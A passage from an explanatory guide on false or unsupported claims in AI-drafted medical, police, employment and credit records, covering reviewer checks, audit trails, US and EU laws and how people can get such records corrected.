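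A list also misses stigma that doesn't depend on particular words. Huang and colleagues' rewriting instructions for their models included mentioning clinically irrelevant social or economic details as a way of maligning a patient. No list can cover that, because "lives in a hostel" may be essential in a discharge plan and unnecessary in a note about a rash.

Chen and colleagues warn that too many false flags could make clinicians hesitant and their records vague. When the software finds a match, it should therefore only prompt the worker to look at the sentence. If it automatically changed "refused" to "declined" in a note about a treatment that nobody had offered, the sentence would still be false, even though it sounded kinder.

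## Reviewing drafts and keeping the evidence behind them

Some unsupported claims will get past any verifier, so the person who signs the record is usually the last one who can stop them. But a signature is a weak check, because people sign drafts they haven't read, and even someone who reads every word can miss a plausible error. Reading the draft can also change what they remember.

### Why a conscientious person signs a false draft

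Suppose a doctor sees 25 patients a day for ten minutes each. Replaying every recording would take more than four hours, so the doctor will check the drafts from memory, probably late in the day. The promise of saved time adds to the pressure to review quickly. Axon advertises that Draft One halves the time officers spend writing reports, but according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025), the police in Anchorage, Alaska, found no time savings in a three-month trial and dropped the product. A department that bought a tool to save time has little reason to insist on careful review if the review uses up the time saved.

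Reviewers do catch absurd mistakes. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted police report had an officer turning into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing on a television near the body camera. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), which retells the story from the broadcaster FOX 13, contrasts it with a more dangerous error, in which a draft has a suspect reaching "into" his waistband when he had only reached "toward" it. The wrong word turns an ambiguous movement into a man going for a gun. A tired reader could easily miss it because everything else in the sentence would be true.

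A supervisor who wasn't at the scene has even less chance of catching an unsupported claim. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) mentions AI-drafted reports that referred to officers who had never been there. An officer who was there should notice that error, but someone who has only the report can't. The senior officers who rated police reports without knowing which were AI-assisted approved those as often as the others, even though they thought the AI-assisted ones were less accurate.

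### How a draft can change the reviewer's memory

Checking a draft from memory works only if reading the draft doesn't change the memory. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested this with 432 people in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. Participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report about it that was either accurate or contained false details. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

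The false details made people's memories significantly less accurate and influenced how they viewed the incident. The effects were greatest in people who identified strongly with the police, which is worrying because most people who review police reports are police officers.

The researchers also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage. In the published article, they call both "largely effective", but in an abstract for a May 2026 conference, Spearing and colleagues describe them as giving "partial protection". Both can be true if the safeguards removed much but not all of the harm. Telling reviewers to look for errors takes almost no effort, so it's worth doing, but some false details will probably still affect what they remember.

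The participants had learned about the incident from a written summary. An officer who was there may remember it better and be less likely to accept false details, or may remember it worse if it was frightening and quick. The results therefore apply more directly to sergeants and prosecutors, who also know an incident mainly from reading about it.

### Reviewers add words of their own

Editing doesn't always make a draft fairer. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, used their list of stigmatizing terms to compare AI drafts with the signed text in 66,297 sections of outpatient notes. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed sections. Doctors removed a term from 23.2% of the drafts that had any, and added one to 7.8% of the drafts that had none.

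These percentages overstate how much stigma the notes contain. The most common matches in the drafts were "control" and "believes", which together made up 52% of matches. "Control" can be neutral, as in "blood pressure under good control", and "believes" may only show whose opinion is being recorded. "Failure" came fourth, presumably because of heart and kidney failure, and the list also matched "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a liver disease.

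The increase after editing is also hard to interpret. Doctors most often added "states" and "apparently", and these two words account for more than half of the net rise in matches. "Apparently" can suggest that a patient is lying, but adding it can also correct a claim that the draft stated too firmly. Adding "states" may have turned an unsupported statement of fact into a properly attributed report.

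A few of the doctors' additions look worse: "unreliable" (13 times), "adamant" and "nonadherence" (12 each), and "poor historian" (11). Doctors also removed "demanding" 25 times and "unpleasant" 20 times, although some of those may have described a job or a smell. These counts are tiny for a collection this size, and nobody compared either version with the recordings, so the study can't show whether the doctors' wording about patients or the software's is harsher. Still, a clinic that checks AI drafts for stigmatizing language should also check the final text, because the doctor may have added some.

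### A review procedure

Before opening the draft, the signatory should write a few lines about what they remember. For Daniel's visit, the doctor might write "not sleeping, looks exhausted, no diagnosis yet, ask about mood next time". A claim in the draft that Daniel has depression would then conflict with the doctor's own notes. The notes also record what the microphone couldn't pick up, such as how tired he looked.

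The best evidence for this step comes from research on police officers who discuss an incident before reporting it. *Writing Alone or Together* describes an experiment in which some officers wrote their own reports before the discussion. Afterwards, 59% of them changed their reports, but none added an error they had overheard. Colleagues' errors did spread when officers hadn't written first. One explanation is that people who have made the effort to recall an event are more likely to notice when another version differs. The errors came from colleagues, so applying the result to AI drafts is an inference, though a reasonable one.

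Officers should also write down what they remember before they watch the footage. Anderson et al. (2025), who compared body-camera footage with officers' reports, explain that researchers, legal scholars and civil-liberties groups object to officers watching footage before they write, partly because it may alter the officers' memories. Anderson et al. cite a study in which people who had watched the footage changed their reports to include only what the camera showed.

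The University of Sydney's *Truth can be obscured by bodycam footage* (2020) summarises that study more favourably. It says that watching the footage made people's statements more complete and accurate in most cases, but that some people left out true information. The study itself, *Law and (rec)order*, also cites a small trial in which 11 officers wrote statements, watched their footage and then amended the statements. The amended versions were more accurate, although some errors remained. It therefore makes sense to write a statement before watching the footage, amend it afterwards and keep both versions, so that true details the camera missed aren't lost.

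Next, the signatory compares each diagnosis, motive and trait in the draft with the recording. If each of the doctor's 25 notes contains two such claims and each claim takes 30 seconds to check, this adds 25 minutes to the day instead of four hours. The software can help by playing the few seconds around the passage that supposedly supports the claim. If it can't find a passage, the signatory should delete the claim or enter it as their own, with their reasons. Other critical claims, such as allergies, need the same check.

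Reviewers can spot some doubtful claims before playing the recording. Draft One works only from audio, so if its draft says that someone "made a threatening gesture", either a person described the gesture aloud or the software inferred it. Reviewers also have reason to be wary of "yeah", because people often say it to show that they're listening. EFF asks whether the software might record it as agreement or even a confession.

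### Testing the reviewers

A supervisor can find out how well this works by comparing a random sample of signed records with their recordings. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that about three-quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, so they have hardly any technical staff. Even a department that small could check 20 reports a month. If it found no unsupported attributions in a year, the true rate would probably be below about 1.25%, by the 3/n rule.

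Sampling shows what got through, but reviewers may have had few errors to catch. A seeded error is a false claim that a supervisor deliberately puts into a draft to see whether the reviewer notices. Suppose a clinic seeds 50 drafts with one unsupported attribution each and the reviewers catch 30, or 60%. If they also removed 12 real unsupported attributions from the same drafts, the original number was probably about

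12 / 0.60 = 20

which means that about eight real ones got through. With only 50 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 46% to 72%, so the number missed could easily be anywhere from five to 14.

The estimate of how many errors reviewers catch depends on how realistic the seeded errors are. Absurd errors show only whether anyone opened the draft, and reviewers will catch a much smaller share of plausible ones. Past unsupported claims from the same tool make better seeds.

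Seeding a live record with false claims is dangerous, because a reviewer who misses a false allergy would sign it into the patient's file. It's safer to use copies of old cases, with their recordings, in a separate training system. If an organisation does seed live drafts, the software has to remove the false claim before filing, whatever the reviewer does. Spearing and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since a seeded detail could distort the reviewer's memory of a real person. The supervisor should show the reviewer the correct version straight away.

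### What an audit trail can prove

An audit trail is the saved source material, AI draft, edits and approvals from which someone can trace where a claim came from. Each item answers a different question:

| Item | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | What people said, and what the camera saw | What happened out of range |
| Transcript | Whether the software misheard something | Whether the words were true |
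| First AI draft | Which claims came from the software | Whether anyone noticed them |
| Instructions and model version | What the software was supposed to do | That a rerun would give the same draft |
| Dated edits | Who changed a claim, and when | Why they changed it |
| The verifier's flags and the replies | Whether the signatory had a warning | That unflagged claims were sound |
| Signature, with the times of opening and signing | Who took responsibility, and how long they could have spent | That they read the draft |
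| List of recipients | Where a correction has to go | Who acted on the error |

Suppose Daniel's police report includes the phrase "fled to avoid the police". If the phrase is in the first draft and the recording doesn't support it, the software wrote it and the officer didn't remove it. If the first draft has "left" instead, the officer changed it to "fled" and should be able to explain why. If the police kept only the final report, nobody can tell whether the software or the officer wrote the phrase.

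The times when a draft was opened and signed can also matter. An officer who opened a draft at 23:10 and signed it at 23:11 can't have compared it with 40 minutes of footage.

### Draft One and its missing drafts

Draft One keeps almost none of this. According to an EFF investigation published in July 2025, a variant of ChatGPT writes the draft from body-camera audio. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it and made it consistent with their recollection, and can then copy it into the police report. When they close the window, the draft disappears, and the system keeps no record of which words the software wrote.

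Axon chose this design. At a public discussion of the product, an Axon manager said the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches for our customers and our attorney's offices". Disclosure here means handing material over to people such as defence lawyers. The manager added that customers wouldn't have to worry about extra copies circulating. Another Axon representative argued that an officer who uses a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either.

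The word-processor comparison isn't convincing. Officers write their own drafts in a word processor, but software writes Draft One's text, and the officer may have accepted some of it without noticing. EFF similarly argues that the result combines the work of two parties. The worry about extra copies is more reasonable, because an AI draft can contain false claims that the officer rightly deleted. But that is an argument for restricting access to drafts, and the people with most reason to see them include defendants accused in the report.

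Draft One keeps a log, but it shows little more than that an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting. EFF found that departments couldn't list their AI-drafted reports unless each report contained a notice they could search for. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no way to produce such a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which required a notice, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon tracked the use of Draft One internally and could export the data for a department that asked.

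The signed statement isn't foolproof either. Axon told one Colorado department about a bug that had at least three times let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

In December 2025, EFF still described Axon's Draft One as erasing the first draft. It warned that an officer whose testimony contradicted the report could blame the software, and that nobody could easily disprove that claim. California has since made it unlawful for police to use such a tool without saving the first draft. When the governor signed the law, EFF said Axon would have to change the product, officers would have to save the drafts themselves, or departments would have to stop using Draft One. A buyer should ask the vendor to retrieve the first draft of a report filed a week earlier, instead of relying on a promise that the product complies.

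### What California and Utah require

California's *Penal Code section 13663* has applied since January 2026. Utah's law, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took effect in May 2025 and asks for less:

| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in the report | A set sentence about AI use, plus the name of every AI program used | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content |
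| Officer's confirmation | A signature verifying that they reviewed the report and that the facts are true and correct | A certification that they read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
| First AI draft | The agency keeps it for as long as the final report | No duty to keep it |
| Audit trail | The agency records who used the AI and which footage it used, for as long as it keeps the report | No duty to keep one |

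Daniel's lawyer can learn from a notice that software helped write the report, but not which sentences it wrote. With the draft saved under California's law, the lawyer can compare the two versions line by line, which makes that law much more useful to someone who wants to challenge a particular claim.

California's law still has gaps. It defines the first draft as the initial text that AI produces alone, so if an officer generates three versions and uses the third, the agency apparently has to keep only the first. The law requires the audit trail to identify the footage but doesn't specify how long the agency must keep that footage. It also covers only tools that draft from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The Federation of American Scientists describes other tools in which officers type in the facts, and these seem to fall outside the law. Utah's notice and certification rules,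 by contrast, apply to any police record created with the help of generative AI.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further by making police publish which safeguards their AI tools offered and whether officers had to use them. Its examples of safeguards included a minimum amount of editing and a setting that inserts obvious errors into drafts. The bill passed the state Senate 28–0 but died in the House on March 6, according to FastDemocracy's record of its progress, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

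Few other states have rules this specific. In June 2026, Kiowa County Press' *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* counted "at least two" states with laws on AI-written police reports, California and Utah. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026) also covers laws in Texas and Colorado, but the Texas law focuses on transparency and banned uses, and the Colorado law on discrimination by high-risk systems. At the end of November, New York lawmakers were still weighing how much oversight police AI needs (Wooten, 2026, *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*).

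Prosecutors can set their own rules without waiting for a law. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses any police narrative written with AI assistance, although it hopes such reports will become reliable enough to accept.

### How long to keep the recordings

Keeping everything would make errors easiest to trace, but it can harm the people in the recordings. A recording of a medical visit may include remarks about relatives, a voice that others could recognise, and embarrassing details that the doctor rightly left out of the note. A leaked recording could therefore do more harm than a leaked note. Some patients may also say less if they know the recording will exist for years.

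Saved drafts are less intrusive because they are only text, but they preserve mistakes. If the software writes that Daniel fled and the officer deletes the sentence, California law still requires the agency to keep the false sentence for as long as it keeps the report. Under the same law, an AI draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, which should make it harder for a lawyer to present the deleted sentence as the officer's earlier account. Someone who finds the draft could still believe it, though. An organisation should store drafts separately from the record, where ordinary searches and AI summarising tools can't reach them, and open them only for audits, disputes and court cases.

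Keeping the footage behind a police report usually adds little privacy risk, since the footage already exists as potential evidence. The police mainly need to avoid deleting it while the report can still affect someone.

Medical and social-care recordings are a harder case because many are made only to produce the note. As a compromise, an organisation could keep the audio for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and make sure the person can read the note within the first few days. If the person disputes the note, the organisation would keep the recording until the dispute ends. It could keep a random sample for longer, with consent, for audits. For the most harmful attributions, it could also keep the short stretch of audio around each claim and delete the rest.

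Someone who first reads their file two years later will still find most of the evidence gone. I would accept that for a note about a sore throat, but not for a social-care assessment that could decide where a child lives.

The contract with the vendor matters as much as the deletion date. California bars vendors from selling or sharing the police data they process, except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order. But it lets vendors access the data for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement", which could cover almost any development work. A clinic or council that wants tighter limits has to write them into its contract, including a deadline for the vendor to delete its copies.

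## Meeting the rules for credit and employment files

Suppose Daniel applies for a job. The interviewer asks why he left his last one, and he says, "I'd rather not go into it while there's a dispute going on." An AI tool summarises the interview for the hiring manager and writes "Evasive about his reasons for leaving." The recording supports "declined to say why he left; mentioned an ongoing dispute". "Evasive" suggests that he was hiding something, which is a claim about his motive, and the summary leaves out his reason for not answering.

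Whether Daniel can see the summary, dispute it or sue over it depends on who produced it, what went into it and where he lives.

### Where AI writes about applicants, staff and borrowers

Employers can use AI to compile candidate profiles, summarise interviews, and draft performance reviews and reports of workplace investigations. Lenders can use it for loan memos, which make the case for or against a loan. Banks can also use it for suspicious-activity reports, which alert the authorities to possible crimes. These invented examples show how an unsupported claim could enter each kind of document:

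| Document | What the source material shows | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate profile | Three jobs in four years | Likely to be disloyal |
| Performance review | Two missed deadlines | Lacks commitment |
| Workplace investigation | Two people remember an argument differently | Daniel lied about the argument |
| Loan memo | Income that varies from month to month | Financially irresponsible |
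| Suspicious-activity report | Three cash deposits in a week | Split the deposits to avoid detection |

There is far less evidence about errors in these documents than about errors in medical notes. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing AI-drafted reviews, investigation reports, loan memos or suspicious-activity reports with their source material.

The best-known dispute over candidate profiles is *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), a complaint by two job applicants against a company whose software ranks candidates. They call the company's information "often inaccurate" but don't identify a false statement about either of them. They say they had no chance to review their reports, which may be why they give no examples. The nearest evidence comes from a test by Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, in which a model without special training was very poor at inferring personality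 from recorded interviews.

### When a profile is a consumer report

The main US law here is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which covers "consumer reports" used for employment as well as credit. According to J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, information must meet two conditions to count as a consumer report. It must bear on one of seven characteristics of a person. Someone must also use it, or expect to use it, to decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose the Act permits. The seven characteristics include character and general reputation, so calling someone "evasive" meets the first condition.

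The report must also come from a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply such reports to others, usually for a fee.

Most internal documents, such as an employer's own interview notes, performance reviews and disciplinary records, fall outside the Act because no consumer reporting agency produced them. Using AI to draft them probably doesn't change that. The U.S. Code (2011) also excludes a report that contains only the reporter's own "transactions or experiences" with the person. A reference directly from a former employer isn't a consumer report either, even if software wrote it.

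An employer that hires an outside investigator to look into suspected misconduct is generally exempt from the usual consumer-report procedure. If it then dismisses or disciplines someone because of the findings, it must give them a summary of the findings' nature and substance, but it doesn't have to name the sources. An employee could therefore learn that they were accused of lying in an AI-written report without seeing the passage the software based the accusation on.

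A product can also help recruiters check applicants without being a consumer report. LinkedIn's reference searches listed people in an employer's network who had worked at the same company as an applicant at the same time. According to the law firm Mintz (2015), a federal magistrate judge in California held that the results were not consumer reports.

If Daniel's prospective employer recorded the interview and summarised it for its own use, the FCRA almost certainly doesn't apply. He may have to rely on state employment law or a defamation claim. But if an outside company interviews him, adds information from other sources and sells the summary to the employer, the summary is probably a consumer report, and both the company and the employer have several duties.

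### Accuracy, and notice before a refusal

Before obtaining the report, the employer must tell Daniel about it in a separate document and get his permission. The employer must also certify to the agency that it has done so and will follow the rules on notice.

The agency must follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of the information. A single error doesn't automatically break the law, because the duty concerns procedures. But an agency would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable if it let a model describe people's character and never compared the summaries with the recordings. It would have a much better defence if it compared each attribution with the recording and kept the results of regular audits.

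If the employer plans to reject Daniel even partly because of the report, it must first give him a copy and a summary of his rights. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), the employer then waits a reasonable time and sends a second notice if it rejects him. This notice identifies the agency and explains that Daniel can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report has to send a notice only after the decision.

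The first notice matters most to Daniel because he may still be able to change the employer's mind. He could point out that he declined to answer one question and gave a reason, and ask the manager to listen to that part of the recording.

### Disputing the report

Daniel can also dispute the summary with the agency, which must reinvestigate free of charge under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*. The main deadlines are:

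| What the agency must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell whoever supplied the disputed information | 5 business days after receiving the dispute |
| Finish the reinvestigation | 30 days after receiving the dispute, or up to 45 if Daniel sends further relevant information during the first 30 |
| Send the results in writing, with a revised report | 5 business days after finishing |

The agency must correct or delete information that it finds inaccurate or incomplete, or that it can't verify. The rule on unverifiable information helps people challenge AI-written claims. The agency can use a recording to verify that Daniel declined to answer, but not that he was trying to hide something. If it has deleted the recording, it may not be able to verify even that he declined.

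The agency might argue that "evasive" is an opinion and can't be inaccurate. Daniel should therefore also make the more concrete objection that the summary is incomplete because it omits the reason he gave. If the dispute doesn't resolve the problem, he can add a short statement to his file. If the agency deletes the claim, he can ask it to notify employers who received the report in the previous two years.

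The timetable is a serious weakness. The Act doesn't fix how long an employer must wait between its two notices, and many wait about five business days. The agency may take 30 days to reinvestigate, and the employer doesn't have to keep the job open until it finishes, so Daniel could lose the job even if he wins the dispute.

### The false terrorist alerts in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

In 2011, a car dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report contained an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion, the credit reporting agency, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files.

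In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue for damages over the inaccurate alerts. Federal courts can hear a claim only from someone who has suffered concrete harm, and the majority compared this harm to defamation, which requires someone else to receive the false statement. TransUnion had not sent the other 6,332 people's reports to businesses, and the risk that it might do so later wasn't enough for damages, although such a risk can sometimes justify a court order to prevent the harm.

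Justice Thomas argued in dissent that TransUnion had violated rights Congress gave to each of these people, and that this should be enough for them to sue in federal court. He also pointed out that the ruling limits only federal courts, so state courts might still hear such claims.

TransUnion argued that the alerts were merely misleading, since they reported a match between names. The Court's majority replied that being labelled a "potential terrorist" causes a harm closely related to that of being labelled a terrorist. An agency therefore can't count on hedged wording in an AI draft, such as "possibly evasive", to protect it.

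Daniel would struggle to get damages in federal court if his summary never left the agency's database, but his position is much stronger once the hiring manager has received it. The list of recipients in an audit trail is therefore valuable evidence.

### The suit against Eightfold AI

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court on January 20, 2026. Both have long experience in project management and had applied for jobs at companies that use Eightfold's software, including PayPal and Microsoft. Neither got an interview. Bhaumik received an automated rejection from Microsoft two days after applying for a job there.

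*Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* describes how Eightfold produces a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. A language model first compares the applicant's profile with the job description. The software then calculates features such as skill overlap, the applicant's likely future job titles and how closely the applicant resembles people who have done well in the role. A final model turns these features into a score, using tens of millions of past candidate-job pairings with known outcomes.

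The complaint also quotes Eightfold's privacy policy, which lists inferences about a person's "attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes" among the data the company collects. The law firm Akin mentions the more specific labels "team player" and "introvert" in *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and supplied reports without the certifications and notices the FCRA requires. They can seek between $100 and $1,000 each for willful violations, plus punitive damages. They also rely on a California law that provides for at least $10,000. They don't have to prove that a particular score was wrong, so winning the case wouldn't show how accurate the profiles are.

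Eightfold argues that it supplies software for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) describes a later brief in which the company denies compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports. The company calls the FCRA a solution "to a different problem".

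The disagreement is partly about facts. The plaintiffs say Eightfold's own privacy policy confirms that it takes professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub to build candidate profiles. If it does, it looks more like an agency, but if it only analyses what an applicant gave one employer, it looks more like an ordinary office tool. It is harder to say whether training a model on other people's careers counts as assembling or evaluating information about this applicant.

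Eightfold moved the case to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on its motion to dismiss on August 4, 2026. She had not ruled by about the start of September, according to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. No later ruling seems to have appeared.

Even if the plaintiffs win, applicants would find a score harder to dispute than a false job title, because it's not clear what would make "2.5 out of 5" inaccurate. The agency could at least disclose the facts and inferences behind the score, so that the applicant could dispute those.

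### Current US policy

In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in guidance that the FCRA can cover algorithmic scores used for employment. In the Bureau's view, a company could be "assembling" information when it collects data to train a scoring model. The Trump administration rescinded the guidance in 2025. Epstein Becker Green points out that this didn't change the statute, so the courts still have to decide what it covers.

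The administration also wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, but a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would leave states free to regulate how employers use AI. Illinois already requires employers to tell applicants and staff when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. From October 2027, Connecticut will require some employers to disclose which categories of personal data their tools analyse and how. Daniel could learn from these notices that software had assessed him, but not necessarily that it had called him evasive.

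### Why "evasive" is not a reason to refuse a loan

Suppose Daniel applies for a loan instead, and an AI-drafted memo describes him as evasive about his income. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell him its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell him that he can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A reference to internal standards or a failing credit score isn't enough.

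A lender that refuses someone because of an invented trait has no lawful reason to give them. If the lender writes "You were evasive", Daniel still won't know what was wrong with his application. If it writes "unable to verify income" without having tried, the reason is specific but untrue. The lender would have to go back to the application and find a proper reason, such as a missing payslip. If it finds none, it should reconsider the refusal.

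The rule is weaker against an invented fact. "Missed two payments in March" is specific, and the lender may really have relied on it. Daniel would recognise the error and could send his bank statements, but the reasons rule may expose it only after the refusal. The lender should therefore check such claims against the source material before making the decision.

### Reports the customer never sees

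US banks must report suspected crimes to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts that call for a report. Federal law broadly protects banks from lawsuits over these suspicious-activity reports, and the FCRA's dispute procedure doesn't cover the reports. Banks also may not tell a customer that a report exists, so the customer would probably never know if it included an invented motive.

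A bank's suspicious activity reports have to include suspicions, so a verifier shouldn't delete every claim about possible wrongdoing. It should check that someone at the bank holds the suspicion and that the facts behind it are real. "Three deposits, each just below the level that triggers an automatic report; the analyst suspects deliberate splitting" is acceptable if the deposits were made and the analyst does suspect this. "The customer split the deposits to avoid detection" presents the suspicion as fact. Someone at the bank should check every motive the report gives before filing, because the customer can't correct it later.

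### The EU's rules and their dates

In the EU, Daniel's case depends partly on how the software concluded that he was evasive. Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment too, but limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as face or voice. A tool that judged Daniel by his tone of voice might break the law, but the ban would not cover one that read only the transcript.

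It's unclear whether the ban applies even to the voice-based tool, because evasiveness may be an intention rather than an emotion. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers both, but the ban mentions only emotions.

The Act also treats AI for evaluating job candidates, staff or people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must test these systems' accuracy, make them keep logs and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers must inform the people affected, and anyone who receives a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Some tools that only do preparatory work are exempt, but not if they profile people. A summariser that rates applicants' character is therefore unlikely to qualify.

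These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027. General data-protection rights apply in the meantime.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers more specific protection, through national laws that have had to apply since November 20, 2026. Lenders must base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a borrower's finances, and may not take it from social networks. If the assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision. Daniel could then ask the reviewer what in his income or spending supports the word "evasive".

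## Getting a medical, police or care record corrected

A US credit agency has to delete a disputed claim it can't verify. Hospitals, police forces and councils have more freedom to keep what they wrote. Even when they agree a claim is wrong, they often add a correction and leave the original in place.

### How to make the request

Suppose Daniel finds "Has depression" in his medical record. He should first ask for the whole record and its audit trail, including the recording, the first AI draft and the list of recipients. Many organisations delete recordings on a schedule, so he should ask in the same message that this one be kept until the dispute is over.

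He then needs to identify the exact claim, because the practice can't check a general complaint like "My notes are wrong." He should also look for other places where the record repeats the claim, such as a diagnosis code or a referral letter.

Daniel can't prove that he isn't depressed, but he doesn't have to. He may be able to show that no clinician has ever diagnosed him. The recording would be the best evidence, followed by a statement from the doctor. A later finding that he is well would help less, since he could have been depressed at the time.

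The request itself can be short:

> My record of March 2 says "Has depression". No clinician has diagnosed me with it. In the recording, I say that my sister thinks I'm depressed and that I don't know whether I am. Please replace the sentence with "Says his sister thinks he is depressed; says he doesn't know whether he is", remove the diagnosis code, and tell me who has received the original.

People increasingly ask a chatbot to write such letters. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that Ireland's regulator advises people to "submit something short and to the point". A chatbot that pads out a complaint may also add an unsupported claim.

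### Getting hold of the recording in the US

The main US law on medical privacy, HIPAA, generally gives patients a right to see their records within 30 days. Under one exception in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a provider may withhold information that someone other than a health care provider gave under a promise of confidentiality. If Daniel's sister had phoned the practice in confidence, he might never see what she said.

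A patient may also be unable to get the recording of a visit. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* reports that Gail Renee Raphael wanted the recording an AI scribe made of her March 2026 telehealth visit with her primary care doctor. A Washington State judge ruled that she had no right to it. According to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the judge considered the audio administrative and similar to handwritten notes.

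The comparison is weak when the dispute is about accuracy, because a recording shows what the patient said, not just what the doctor thought worth writing down. Other courts don't have to follow this ruling, but until more of them decide the question, a US patient can't count on getting the audio. A patient can avoid the problem by making a second recording on a phone, with the doctor's permission.

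The rules on access may soon change. In July 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that a revised privacy rule was awaiting White House approval. The expected change to the access rules is about requests to send copies to third parties, so it probably wouldn't help someone in Raphael's position.

### Amending a US medical record

HIPAA also lets patients ask for an amendment for as long as the provider keeps the record. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020) gives the provider 60 days to act, plus one extension of up to 30 days if it explains the delay in writing. It may refuse for four reasons:

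- It didn't create the information, unless the patient has reason to believe that whoever did is no longer available to amend it.
- The information isn't in the "designated record set", roughly the records that providers and insurers use to make decisions about people.
- The patient has no right to inspect it.
- It is accurate and complete.

If a referral letter contains a false diagnosis, the specialist who received it can send the patient back to the doctor who wrote it. The patient should start with that doctor, because if the doctor accepts the amendment and notifies the specialist, the specialist must amend their copy too.

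Under the rule, a provider that accepts an amendment request must at least identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it, but it doesn't have to erase anything. "Has depression" can stay on the first page with the correction on the tenth. Daniel should ask the provider to put the correction beside the original sentence and remove the code from his list of current conditions. The provider can do both because the rule only sets a minimum.

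A provider that refuses a correction must explain why in plain language. Daniel can then submit a statement of disagreement, which the provider may limit to a reasonable length and may answer with a rebuttal. After that, whenever the provider discloses the disputed information, it must include the documents from the dispute or an accurate summary of them. If Daniel doesn't submit a statement, he can ask the provider to include his request and the refusal with future disclosures.

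A statement worded "Patient denies that he is depressed" can read like another symptom, while "No clinician has made this diagnosis; see the recording of March 2" gives the next doctor something to check.

Daniel can complain to the provider or the US health department, but HIPAA doesn't let him sue over a refusal.

### Correction under EU and UK law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version cover most records outside policing. They require organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, even if nobody complains. A council that finds its software has falsely recorded suicidal thoughts should therefore check the other files that the same version of the software produced.

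People can also ask for rectification, which means correcting inaccurate data or completing incomplete data. While the organisation checks a disputed claim, they can demand restriction, which lets it store the claim but use it only in a few situations, such as with the person's consent or to protect someone else's rights. For Daniel, restriction could stop the practice from sending "Has depression" to anyone else during the check.

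| | US medical records under HIPAA | EU and UK records under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 60 days, plus up to 30 | One month, plus up to two more for complex or numerous requests |
| Use during the dispute | No general duty to restrict it | The person can demand restriction |
| Result of a successful request | At least an attached or linked amendment | Corrected or completed data |
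| Who gets notice | People the patient names, and others the provider knows may rely on the claim to the patient's harm | Every recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| After a refusal | Statement of disagreement; complaint to the health department | Complaint to the regulator, or court action |

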